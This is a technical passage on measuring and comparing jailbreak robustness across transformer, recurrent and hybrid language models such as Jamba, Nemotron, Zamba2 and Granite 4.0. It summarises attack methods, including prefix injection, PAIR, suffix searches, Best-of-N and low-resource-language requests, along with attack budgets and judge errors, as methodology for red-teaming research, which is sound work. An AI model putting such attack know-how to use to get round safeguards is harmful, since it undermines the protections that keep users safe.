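NVIDIA changed its safety training between Nemotron 3 Nano and the larger Nemotron 3 Super. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes the main advance as an explicit response policy, which sorts sensitive requests into classes and assigns each class a type of response. A moderation classifier then removes any training response it flags as unsafe. Both models are hybrids of Mamba and attention layers, but a difference in their refusals could come from this policy.

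*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest model in the family, which has 550 billion parameters and an even more complicated training history. NVIDIA included safety among the many tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good outputs. It also trained more than ten specialised copies as teachers, then trained the main model to match their token probabilities on text the main model had written. To build a transformer with equivalent safety training, researchers would have to repeat all of these stages. NVIDIA has released much of the data and the training recipe, which would help, but training at this size would still be extremely expensive.

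Information about training is useful, but it can't replace a safety test, and good results on plain requests don't show how well a model resists jailbreaks. For example, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) compares an earlier transformer with Llama-3-70B-Instruct on AEGIS, a set of prompts covering 13 categories of risk, and finds the two about equally safe, but it also warns that the NVIDIA model is susceptible to existing jailbreaks. If a hybrid's developer published only results on plain requests, readers could easily overestimate how well the model would resist an attacker.

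### Why the scores cannot be ranked

The main published safety tests of these hybrids differ in almost every respect.

| Model | Tester | Prompts | Attacks | Result | Transformers on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | AI21 | RealToxicity | none | average toxicity 8.1 | Gemma-2 9B: 8.2 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | Haize Labs, paid by AI21 | 60,000 prompts on 60 rules | adversarial wording of various kinds | average violation 5.4 out of 10 | none |
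| Jamba 1.5 Mini and 1.5a | Enkrypt AI, paid by AI21 | probably 180 | jailbreaks mixed with other prompts | 61.7% and 14.4% harmful | Mistral Small: 60.6%; Aya 23: 58.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | NVIDIA | two content-safety datasets | none named | no score in the safety sheet | none named |
| Zamba2-7B | Bosco and Srinivasan | harmful requests | prefix injection | 31.7% harmful | Llama-3.1-8B: 25.0%; Mistral-7B: 98.0% |

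Jamba 1.5a's lower rate (14.4%, against 31.7% for Zamba2) does not show that it is safer, because the two models were tested with different prompts. Bosco and Srinivasan tested Zamba2 with one type of jailbreak on every request. Enkrypt's tests of Jamba mixed jailbreaks with prompt injections, requests at the edge of what its policy allows, and attacks that switch between languages, and the published rate combines them all. A larger share of prompts that are easier to refuse would by itself lower Jamba's rate, just as Zamba2's rate was lower on plain requests.

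Two safety tests of the same model can also give very different impressions. Jamba 1.5 Mini met AI21's target in one and produced harmful outputs 61.7% of the time in the other. Even scores reported under the same benchmark name may not be comparable. AI21 first reported 39.8 for Jamba 1.5 Mini on MMLU-Pro and 46.1 on Arena Hard, and Boettcher later reported 44.67 and 43.4 for what should be the same model. These differences are as large as many of the gaps between competing models, even though the benchmarks have fixed questions. Safety tests are likely to vary more because each tester writes its own prompts and picks its own judge.

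Measured jailbreak success also depends on how the judge defines it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) gives examples of answers that neither refuse nor contain anything harmful, and of answers that open with a refusal but then provide harmful help. A judge that checks for refusals will score both kinds differently from one that checks for harm. This is a practical problem for Jamba 1.5a, because about three-quarters of its refusals on Arena Hard were partial, giving a disclaimer and then some general information. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that earlier automated judges greatly overstated jailbreak success compared with human judges, partly because many counted any answer without a refusal as a success.

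Models' safety rankings can also depend on the type of attack. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested leading closed models with single prompts and with conversations of several turns, and the models ranked differently in the two tests. A hybrid that did well against single prompts could do much worse against an attacker who keeps trying over several turns.

Results for Jamba and Nemotron are also a poor guide to other downloadable hybrids, such as IBM's Granite 4, Falcon-H1, Google's RecurrentGemma, Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear. These models combine attention with different kinds of recurrent layer, and each developer does its own post-training. Given the fourfold change within a single architecture, there is little reason to assume that one hybrid's refusal rate will resemble another's.

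## What to match in the models before comparing architectures

Developers' training choices can hide an effect of architecture or look like one, so a fair test needs models that differ only in the layers being compared. The jailbreak studies have not used such models. Bosco and Srinivasan, for example, compared released chat models from several developers. Vision researchers had the same problem in 2021. Two groups had reported that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks, and another group then found that the advantage against adversarial attacks came from other differences between the models.

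### Convolutional networks against vision transformers

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that earlier comparisons set ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, against ViT-B, with about 86 million. The models also differed in training data, number of epochs and image augmentation. They replaced ViT-B with DeiT-S, which has about 22 million parameters, and trained both DeiT-S and ResNet-50 for 100 epochs. ResNet-50 then classified 76.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly, and DeiT-S 76.8%.

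After adversarial training with a budget of 4/255, the transformer, DeiT-S, still seemed better, with 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with ResNet-50's 26.4%. But ResNet-50 used the activation function ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, while DeiT-S used GELU, which is smooth. Replacing ReLU with GELU raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 35.5%, the same as DeiT-S's.

An attack that altered patches covering up to 10% of the image gave a similar result. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%, but DeiT-S had been trained on heavily augmented images. When ResNet-50 was trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, it kept 49.1%. Adding random distortions to the training raised this to 52.4%.

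Bai and colleagues describe both changes as adopting the transformer's training recipe, which is right for the augmentation, but an activation function is part of the network. The GELU result therefore shows that the difference came from a minor component of the architecture rather than from attention, not that architecture is irrelevant. A Mamba block also differs from a transformer block in more than its recurrence, including a gate and a short convolution, and any of these could similarly explain a difference in robustness.

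One advantage of transformers remained after the matching: they did better on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard. DeiT-S scored 12.2% and ResNet-50 scored 3.2%, or 6.3% with the best recipe the group found for it. Training ResNet-50 to imitate DeiT-S's outputs brought it to 76.7% on ordinary images but only 5.2% on ImageNet-A. The group credits self-attention, which is plausible, but the networks also differ in how they divide up the image and where they normalise their activations, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

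Another gap remains unexplained. With ordinary training and a perturbation budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level, DeiT-S scored 22.1% under AutoAttack and ResNet-50 scored 17.8%. Bai and colleagues then moved on to adversarial training. VMamba's lead over Swin also comes from ordinary training and very small budgets, so this unexplained gap is the part of the dispute most similar to it.

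### Differences that can pass for architecture

The amount of training text is worth matching because a comparison after a short training run can show a large gap that mostly disappears with longer training. Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, trained Mamba-2 models and transformers with about 8 billion parameters on the same text. After 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 was 17.1 points behind on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, when the prompt contained five worked examples. In a second pair, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, it was 1.4 points behind. Without the worked examples, it went from 9.4 points behind to 1.6 ahead. The longer runs also used a larger batch and a higher learning rate, so the extra text may not explain the whole change.

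Models trained on the same number of tokens can differ in ability. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Olmo Hybrid* that their hybrid reached the MMLU score of a comparable transformer, Olmo 3 7B, with 49% fewer tokens. Researchers therefore can't match both training text and ability. A sensible compromise is to compare the finished models, then repeat the comparison with an earlier checkpoint of the stronger one.

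The models also have to match in ability on the task that the attack disturbs, and an average score can hide a mismatch there. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compared how well the same two models predict each token of a text. The hybrid was better overall, but its advantage nearly vanished on phrases that repeated earlier text, and the transformer was better at choosing closing brackets. An attack that relies on copying from the prompt would therefore test the models on a task where the gap between them differs from their average gap.

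A difference in tokenizer changes the attack. Waleffe and colleagues used a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, while Mamba-2.8B has about 50,000. An attacker who can add 20 tokens has more than 100 trillion times as many suffixes to choose from with the larger vocabulary. The tokenizer also determines how many times a recurrent state decays while the model reads a passage. If 98% of the state's old contents remain after each token, 20% remain after a passage that one tokenizer splits into 80 tokens, and 13% remain if another tokenizer splits the same passage into 100.

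Training on short texts can make a model look resistant to long attacks. Merrill and colleagues found that Falcon-Mamba's score on RULER, a set of long-document tasks, fell from 68.2 at 4,000 tokens to 4.7 at 32,000. A jailbreak that depends on 32,000 tokens of earlier text would probably fail on this model, but only because it can't use the text. The method used to extend a model to long texts also affects its score. At 64,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored 70.9 and a hybrid model scored 76.9 with the same method, while a different method raised the hybrid's score to 85.0.

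Refusal training needs the closest match, because retraining alone cut Jamba 1.5 Mini's harmful outputs about fourfold. The models should be trained on the same examples in the same order for the same number of passes, including any preference training. They should also be trained with the same chat template, the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins. Bosco and Srinivasan's steering of RWKV-6 seemed useless until they used the template it was trained with. Testers should give every model the same system prompt, or none, since using each developer's defaults is fair for comparing products but not architectures. AI21's system prompt erased nearly all of the difference between its two Jamba models.

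### Size and random seeds

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied how robustness changes with size. They turned ten Pythia transformers, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, into text classifiers and attacked them with optimised suffixes. The models had no safety training. On film reviews, attack success fell from almost 100% on the smallest model to less than 20% on the largest. On spam detection, the attack succeeded more often on a model with 6.7 billion parameters than on one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference on a task about word length.

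A mismatch in size could therefore favour either model, and no simple correction would remove its effect afterwards. Safety training makes the problem worse. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to become robust, although they used more computation. If a hybrid has twice as many parameters as the transformer it is compared with, it may learn more from the same refusal data.

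FAR.AI's earlier post on this work, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, reports that using a different random seed, or a checkpoint from slightly earlier in pretraining, can affect robustness more than a twofold and sometimes a tenfold change in model size. In that post, larger models tended to be more robust, but the trend was weak. The 2025 study added a newer model family, Qwen2.5, and another attack, and found no consistent trend in models without safety training.

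Most of the evidence on recurrent language models comes from one trained copy of each model. A confidence interval based on 200 prompts reflects how precisely a study measured that copy, but not how much the result would change if the developer trained the model again.

### Matched models that already exist

Several sets of language models come close to a fair comparison.

| Models | What matches | What differs | Ready for jailbreak tests? |
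|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B | size, training text, context length | ability on the memory test | no, neither has learned to refuse |
| NVIDIA's 8B Mamba-2, hybrid and transformer | text, token count, tokenizer, learning rates | exact size, some abilities | no, they need post-training |
| Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B | tokenizer, main instruction and preference data | pretraining mix, learning-rate schedule, some reasoning data | yes, with some caution |
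| Granite-4.0-Micro and H-Micro | corpus, post-training, chat template | width, position encoding | yes |
| Gemma and RecurrentGemma | developer | amount of training text | only for a rough comparison |

Le Mercier and colleagues chose Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B because their specifications match closely, but Pythia's near-chance score spoiled the comparison. The NVIDIA models from Waleffe and colleagues are larger and were trained on far more text. Their hybrid, which uses attention in only four of its 56 layers, beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. Waleffe and colleagues announced public weights for Mamba-2 and the hybrid but not for the transformer, so outsiders can test what a few attention layers add to a recurrent model but can't compare either model with the transformer.

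Olmo Hybrid keeps a quarter of Olmo 3's attention layers and replaces the rest with Gated DeltaNet. The two models also differ in training, although Li and Merrill call them closely matched in tokenizer, data mixture and training recipe. Merrill and colleagues report in their appendix that the hybrid used an improved data mix from a larger Olmo model, a smoother learning-rate schedule and, late in training, twice the batch size. An early trial with the original mix gave similar benchmark trends, so the mix probably matters little for general ability, but its effect on refusals is unknown.

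The instruction and preference data are identical for the two Olmo models, but the hybrid saw extra examples of tool use in an earlier stage. Merrill and colleagues stopped after preference training, so the right comparison is with Olmo 3 at the same stage. They say they did not consider what the change of architecture means for safety. Running Bosco and Srinivasan's attacks on both models would be useful and take little effort. However, the hybrid's scores drop steeply without two particular software settings, probably because small rounding errors build up in the recurrent state, and a tester who kept the defaults could easily mistake this drop for an effect of the architecture.

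IBM's Granite models are the closest match among finished chat models. Soule and Bergmann, in *IBM Granite 4.0*, write that all of them draw on the same corpus of 22 trillion tokens and share their pretraining methods, post-training and chat template. Two of the models, Micro and H-Micro, each have about 3 billion parameters. Micro is a transformer with 40 attention layers, while H-Micro has four attention layers and 36 Mamba-2 layers. The two may not have trained on exactly the same samples from the corpus.

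The model card for IBM's *Granite-4.0-H-Tiny* reports safety scores for the whole family on two sets of questions meant to draw out harmful answers, with higher scores being better.

| Model | Type | SALAD-Bench | AttaQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | transformer | 97.06 | 86.05 |
| H-Micro | hybrid | 96.28 | 84.44 |
| H-Tiny | hybrid | 97.77 | 86.61 |
| H-Small | hybrid | 97.30 | 86.64 |

The transformer, Micro, scores slightly higher than its matched hybrid, H-Micro, and slightly lower than the other two hybrids. On both tests, the hybrids differ from one another by more than Micro differs from H-Micro. This is the best-matched safety comparison of chat models so far, and it shows no sign that replacing most of the attention layers with Mamba-2 changes how a model handles harmful questions. But the comparison has only one trained copy of each model, the scores are so high that they leave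 little room for a difference, and the card's excellent results on direct questions may not carry over to jailbreaks.

Researchers could repeat the test at other sizes with IBM's *Granite 4.0 Nano* (2025), which adds hybrid and transformer pairs at about 350 million and 1 billion parameters. The names are approximate, since the hybrid called "1B" has about 1.5 billion.

Google's RecurrentGemma is a weaker match for Gemma. Merrill and colleagues list 2 trillion training tokens for its 9-billion-parameter version, and Google trained Gemma models of similar size on more. It also uses attention over a window of about 2,000 tokens, so it can't stand in for a purely recurrent model.

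Another option is to convert a trained transformer into a recurrent model by distillation, training the new model to reproduce the old one's outputs. The two then share a tokenizer and most of their knowledge. But the recurrent model gets extra training, and if that training includes few harmful requests, the model may stop refusing them. Robustness may not transfer with ability: Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 copied DeiT-S's accuracy on ordinary images but not on hard ones. A good control would be to distil the transformer into a new transformer on the same data. If that copy also became easier to jailbreak, recurrence would not be the cause.

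### A training experiment that could separate the causes

None of these sets includes attention, recurrent and hybrid chat models that were all trained the same way. Building one is feasible, since Merrill and colleagues have already trained all three kinds at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with the same data, optimizer settings and feed-forward layers, though without post-training. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) describes hybrids with 31.6 billion parameters (3.2 billion active per token) that differ only in the type of recurrent layer and a small adjustment to keep their sizes equal.

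A robustness experiment could use models of about 3 billion parameters, because smaller ones may refuse too unreliably to be worth attacking. In the test by Howe and colleagues, the smallest Qwen2.5 chat model, with half a billion parameters, refused only 55.6% of harmful requests before any attack, and only models with 3 billion or more refused over 90%.

The researchers would pretrain each of the three architectures five times on the same corpus, with a different seed each time. They would then post-train two copies of each of the 15 models, one on each of two datasets that differ only in their safety examples, to produce 30 chat models. One dataset might contain 1,000 refusals and the other 10,000, with ordinary conversations making up the difference so that both are the same length.

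Training 15 models with 3 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each would take about 8 × 10²² operations, using the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is moderate by current standards, roughly a third of the computation Merrill and colleagues used for Olmo Hybrid alone. The main drawback is the short training, since Mamba-2's poor MMLU score at 1.1 trillion tokens suggests that recurrent models might need more text before the comparison is representative.

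The following attack success rates, in percent, are invented to show how to read the results.

| Safety data | Attention | Recurrent | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 refusals | 40 | 50 | 42 |
| 10,000 refusals | 10 | 35 | 12 |

Comparing models along a row gives the effect of architecture with the data held fixed. The recurrent model is 10 points worse than the transformer with the small set and 25 points worse with the large one. Comparing models down a column gives the effect of the data, which is 30 points for attention and 15 for recurrence. The interaction is the difference between those two effects:

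(35 − 10) − (50 − 40) = 15 points

In this example, the recurrent model learns less from the extra refusals. If it had ended at 20% instead of 35%, the gap would have been 10 points in both rows and the interaction would have been zero. A study with only one set of safety data can't distinguish these two cases. It would report a gap of 10 or 25 points, depending on which set it used.

Interactions between architecture and extra data need careful interpretation, because an attack's success rate can't fall below zero. In the version with no interaction, the extra data lowers that rate by the same number of percentage points for both architectures, but it divides the odds of success by six for attention and by four for recurrence. Researchers should therefore report the change in both percentage points and odds.

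Training with several seeds lets researchers judge whether differences exceed chance. If attack success varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 8 points, and each cell has five independent runs, the difference between two cells has a standard error of 8 × √(2/5), or about 5 points. The standard error of the interaction, which involves four cells, is about 7 points. The invented interaction of 15 points would then be barely convincing, and a 4-point difference between architectures could easily be chance. Using each pretrained model for both sets of safety data helps because some of the model's quirks cancel out when researchers compare the two versions.

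Pretraining one model per architecture and repeating only the post-training would underestimate the noise, though it would take much less compute. All five versions of the recurrent model would share the same pretraining run, so if that run happened to produce a fragile model, the architecture itself would look fragile.

A smaller project could begin with Granite. IBM says the base version of H-Micro has had no safety alignment. Researchers could post-train the base versions of H-Micro and Micro on the same two datasets and measure how much each architecture learns from the same refusals. They would have no purely recurrent model and only one pretraining run per architecture.

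### Whether one recipe is fair to every architecture

Identical training can still be unfair, because a recipe developed for transformers may suit them best. Bai and colleagues got several results that depended on the recipe but could have been mistaken for strong evidence about architecture. When they first tried adversarial training on DeiT-S with its usual strong augmentation, it reached only about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD. Phasing in the augmentation over the first ten epochs raised that to about 44%. Training DeiT-S with the convolutional recipe lowered its accuracy by 8.4 points under a longer PGD attack, and giving ResNet-50 the transformer's optimizer made its adversarial training collapse.

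Language models show signs of the same problem. After nearly the same post-training, Olmo Hybrid scored 13.0 points higher than Olmo 3 on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, but 13.4 points lower on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Merrill and colleagues expect adapting the data to the hybrid to improve its reasoning scores. However, Waleffe and colleagues found in small trials that Mamba and transformers need similar settings. This is reassuring about pretraining but is not evidence about refusals.

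The usual approach is to tune each architecture separately on an equal budget, such as 20 trial runs each over the same ranges of learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of passes through the safety data. Researchers would choose the settings that produce the models most resistant to a development set of attacks without too many refusals of harmless requests. They would then train the final models with new seeds and test them on attacks not used in tuning.

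Transformers still have an advantage with an equal number of trials if the search starts from settings that developers have refined on transformers for years. Drawing the trial settings at random from a wide range would reduce that advantage but would waste some runs on poor settings.

Ideally, a comparison would report results for both the shared recipe and the tuned ones. Results from the shared recipe estimate what happens when a developer swaps the layers and leaves the rest of the pipeline alone, which is roughly what IBM did with Granite. Results from the tuned recipes estimate how robust each architecture can become for the same effort. If a recurrent model does worse with the shared recipe but catches up after tuning, its developer should change the training and can keep the architecture.

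## What to match in the attacks and the measurements

Two models with identical training can still get different scores if the test suits one of them better. Most jailbreak methods come from work on transformers, so a recurrent model may resist them only because nobody designed them for recurrent models. The attacker's budget, the judge and the number of prompts can also create or hide a gap between the models' scores.

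### Attacks that suit each architecture

Even among transformers, an attack that fails on one model may be a poor fit for that model. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven jailbreak methods on five language models. Rainbow Teaming, an automated search in which one language model writes prompts to attack another, succeeded on 98.0% of requests to one Llama 3.1 model and on none to one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Another method, ReNeLLM, succeeded on 97.0% of requests to the same gpt-oss model, so a tester who had tried only Rainbow Teaming would have thought that model very safe.

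Which of two models is more robust can also depend on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared the transformer Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. The extra training lowered the success rate of PAIR, in which an attacker model keeps rewriting its prompt, from 98% to 75%. But it raised the success rate of a gradient-guided suffix search from 36% to 67%.

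Attacks designed for recurrent models have the opposite bias. Le Mercier and colleagues built their triggers to overwrite a hidden state, so a transformer's resistance to them is little evidence that it resists other attacks. A fair test would develop attacks for each architecture with equal effort, run all of them on every model, and count a model as broken on a request if any attack succeeds. The attacks developed for a recurrent model should vary where the harmful request appears and how much text follows it, because both affect how much of the request remains in the state.

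### Gradients through the scan

A suffix search uses gradients to estimate which token swaps would make a compliant answer more likely. In a pure Mamba model, a token affects later positions mainly through the recurrence, since the only other route between positions is a short convolution. The gradient therefore has to pass back through every step of the scan and account for the token's effects on Δ, B and C.

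The fast code that generates text may not support a gradient-based suffix search, because it can run the whole scan as a single operation with no backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients. If the program stops with an error, the tester at least knows about the problem. But if the software treats the scan's output as a constant, the search still runs without most of the information about how the suffix affects the answer. The attack will then probably fail, and the model will look robust.

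Developers train these models with gradients, so a version of the scan with a backward pass must exist, though it may be slower. Bosco and Srinivasan report using a slower version for their gradient attack on Falcon-Mamba. In another appendix, they write that they did not adapt the attack to this model. That sentence is probably left over from an earlier draft, but a paper should state clearly which code produced its gradients.

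Testers can check a gradient by changing one input value slightly and measuring how much the loss changes. If the gradient is 2.0 and the input rises by 0.001, the loss should rise by about 0.002. Testers should repeat this check for tokens far from the answer, where a fault in the scan would matter most.

Even correct gradients can guide an attack poorly. If a state halves at every token, an input from 30 tokens earlier keeps about a billionth of its weight, so the gradient through that part of the state gives the search almost no guidance. As with gradient masking in image classifiers, researchers should therefore follow a failed gradient attack with a gradient-free one, which tries random token swaps and keeps those that make compliance more likely. Both attacks should use the same requests and comparable budgets. If the gradient-free attack does much better, the first attack failed because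 its gradients were uninformative.

If both fail, the case for robustness is stronger but still incomplete. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that people still find worse failures by hand than automated methods do.

### Equal tries, compute and access

Since attacks on language models rarely have a limit like ε, the number of tries and their cost have to take its place.

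He et al. count target calls, the number of responses an attacker gets from the model under attack. On Llama-3.1-8B, after five calls per request, an automated search called TAP had a success rate of 60.5%, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the prompt. After 100 calls, Best-of-N had the higher rate, at 96.0% compared with 91.5% for TAP.

The budget also changes the gap between two models. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

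1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose p is 1% for one model and 2% for another. Their attack success rates differ by one percentage point after one try, by 23 points after 100 (63% and 87%), and by less than one point after 500. A paper that reports results for only one number of tries can therefore make the two models look almost equal or very different, depending on the number it uses.

Some published comparisons give one attack more tries per request than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study that reported 89% success for its own method, with 392 responses per request, and 31% for a rival, with one response per request. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain requests to Llama 2 50 times each, with very random sampling, 83% of the requests succeeded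 at least once. An attack that gets 50 tries per request should therefore be compared with a baseline that sends the plain request 50 times.

Attacks that make the same number of model calls can require different amounts of computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore count arithmetic operations, using the standard estimate that a model with N parameters needs about 2NL operations to process L tokens. Their gradient search tests 128 candidate suffixes at each step, while a template attack only fills in a prompt. On one model with 8 billion parameters, the gradient search needed about 504 trillion operations per request to reach 50% success, and the templates needed about 26 trillion.

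That estimate leaves out the work of comparing pairs of tokens in attention, which is negligible for short prompts. But in a transformer with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and vectors of length 4,096, the comparisons for the 32,000th token take about 17 billion operations, slightly more than the 16 billion in the estimate. A recurrent layer does the same amount of work for each token, however long the prompt is. With long prompts, the same amount of compute therefore allows more tries against the recurrent model, so a tester can't give both models the same number of calls and the same compute.

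The relevant budget depends on the attacker. Someone attacking through a company's website is limited by the number of calls to the model, because the company may notice and close the account, while someone who has downloaded the weights is limited by compute. A good comparison would plot attack success against both calls and compute.

The attacker also needs the same kind of access to each model. A white-box attack on an open hybrid and a black-box attack on a commercial transformer are different tests, and the commercial service may filter prompts or change without notice.

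### Requests, sampling and answer length

Every model should get the same requests, and all of them should be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 requests and found that it included questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests about politics, only one clearly broke the OpenAI policy that the set was meant to reflect. A model that sensibly answers such questions would seem easier to jailbreak than one that refuses them.

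Sampling settings such as temperature control how random the answers are. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 and found no successes with one response per request. With 100 responses per request at the same temperature, their strict judge flagged at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests. Using one temperature for every model is sensible but not perfectly neutral, because answers vary more when a model's predictions are less certain. Repeating the test with each model always choosing its most likely token would show whether this matters.

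A low limit on answer length can hide a defence's failures. When Bosco and Srinivasan raised the limit from 64 to 256 tokens, the success rate of roleplay attacks on the defended Falcon-Mamba rose from 30.0% to 55.0%, while the rate without the defence hardly changed. Since tokenizers differ, 256 tokens may cover more text for one model than for another. Letting answers finish, or cutting them at the same number of words, avoids this problem.

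### Checking the judge against people

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated judges with human verdicts on 596 answers. A classifier built for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it would count about 117 successes for every 100 real ones (recall divided by precision). Three general chat models had recalls between 0.06 and 0.65, and the worst would count only six or seven for every 100.

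A judge that is wrong equally often about every model can be corrected for fairly easily. The harder problem is a judge whose errors differ between models. If an attack really succeeds at rate α, the judge catches a share TPR of the successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of the failures, then on average

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the attack succeeds half the time on both models and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. The gap comes entirely from the judge, which catches 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes on the first model, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

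Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the second model, this is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* recommends correcting for precision, but precision falls when real successes are rare. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, precision is about 95% when half of the attacks succeed, but only about 27% when 2% do. A correction calculated before adding a defence would therefore be badly wrong if the defence made successes that rare.

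Such errors are a real risk when the architectures differ. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's answers become less reliable on other models. Bosco and Srinivasan had two people label 300 answers without knowing which model wrote them. Their main judge agreed with the human consensus on 94.8% of the answers they could check, and all five errors overstated the attack's success. But the stored verdicts behind this figure covered only Falcon-Mamba. On RWKV-6, the judge seems to have heavily overcounted successful attacks in one condition. A study therefore needs human labels for every model and attack it compares.

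The attack and the defence should also not use the judge that scores the results. Rando and colleagues note that a defence that blocked every answer the judge flagged would get a perfect score from that judge.

### Refusals, useless answers and broken text

A model can fail to help an attacker without refusing. One attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested was a harmful request written in a language with little training data. They read 50 of the answers from the transformer Vicuna, and 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counted such answers as successful attacks because they contained no refusal.

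The following results for two models on 100 requests are invented.

| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 60 | 20 |
| Coherent but useless | 5 | 20 |
| Broken text | 5 | 30 |
| Harmful help | 30 | 30 |

Measured attack success would be 40% on A and 80% on B if the judge checked only for refusals, but 30% on both if it checked for harmful help. Neither measure alone shows that B seldom refuses and is often incapable of helping, so it could give harmful help more often if its developer improved the model. Testing both models on harmless tasks of similar difficulty, such as writing detailed instructions for an ordinary repair, would show how much of the difference comes from ability.

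Incoherent text needs its own row because a judge can count it as a success, as happened when Bosco and Srinivasan steered Falcon-Mamba with a direction from its residual stream. Automatic coherence checks also make mistakes. The two checks they compared on 750 answers disagreed about 12% of the time, often because one missed repeated phrases.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything resists every jailbreak, so results on attack success should include an over-refusal rate. Bosco and Srinivasan at first steered Zamba2 towards refusal on every prompt. Steering at the attention layers seemed to protect the model, but it also made it refuse 99.0% of harmless requests.

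If one model has 20% attack success and refuses 5% of harmless requests, and another has 10% and refuses 30%, the second may just be more cautious rather than more robust. Testers could train or prompt each model at several levels of caution, then compare attack success at settings where both refuse the same share of harmless requests. Some of the harmless requests should be worded like jailbreaks. Otherwise, a model that refuses anything with that wording will look better than it is.

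### How many prompts

Suppose attacks really succeed 30% of the time on one model and 40% on another. A common standard is to want an 80% chance of detecting the gap (80% power) while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap. With separate random samples of prompts, each model needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

prompts. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With 100 prompts per model, the chance of detecting the gap is only about 32%. A gap half as large, 30% against 35%, needs almost four times as many prompts, about 1,370 per model.

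Testing both models on the same requests can reduce the number of requests needed. If 15% of requests succeed only on the second model and 5% only on the first, about 150 requests are enough, because the other 80% give the same result on both models and add no noise to the difference. The analysis then has to compare the results request by request.

For a single rate p measured on n prompts, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of

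[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For RWKV-6's 47.5% on 40 prompts, this gives an interval of about 33% to 63%, so the data are consistent with the model resisting anywhere from just over a third to about two-thirds of attacks.

That interval overlaps the one for Llama-3.1-8B, whose rate was 25.0%, but two models' rates can differ even when their intervals overlap. If the two samples are independent, the interval for the 22.5-point difference runs from about 5 to 40 points, which excludes zero. Sampling error alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, though the judge's errors on RWKV-6 might.

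### Why more prompts can't replace more models

None of these calculations allows for the variation between training runs. If the true success rates of separately trained models vary with standard deviation σ, and a study tests m of them on n prompts each, the standard error of their average is roughly

√(σ²/m + p(1 − p)/(mn))

Adding prompts shrinks only the second term. With σ = 8 points and p = 40%, testing one model on 353 prompts gives a standard error of 8.4 points, and increasing that to 10,000 prompts only lowers it to 8.0. Testing five models on 100 prompts each gives a standard error of 4.2 points with 500 prompts in total.

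Bosco and Srinivasan handled a similar problem well when they measured how much a direction carried over from Llama improves a harm detector. They had 120 results, made up of 15 repeats in each of eight categories of harm. The interval for the improvement was 0.035 to 0.057 when they treated all 120 results as independent, and three times as wide, 0.013 to 0.080, when they treated the eight categories as the independent units. By the same reasoning, their single trained RWKV-6 counts as one independent unit in any claim about the architecture, however many prompts they use.

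### A checklist for published comparisons

1. Did the models have the same pretraining and safety training, and how many separately trained models represent each architecture?
2. Did the testers develop attacks for each architecture with equal effort, and run all of them on every model?
3. If a gradient attack failed, did the gradients pass through the recurrent scan, and did a gradient-free attack fail too?
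4. Did the attacker have the same access, number of tries and compute for every model?
5. Were the requests, sampling settings and answer lengths the same?
6. Did people check the judge's verdicts separately for each model and attack?
7. Do the results separate harmful help from refusals, useless answers and broken text?
8. How often did each model refuse harmless requests?
9. Is the gap larger than the uncertainty from both the prompts and the training runs?
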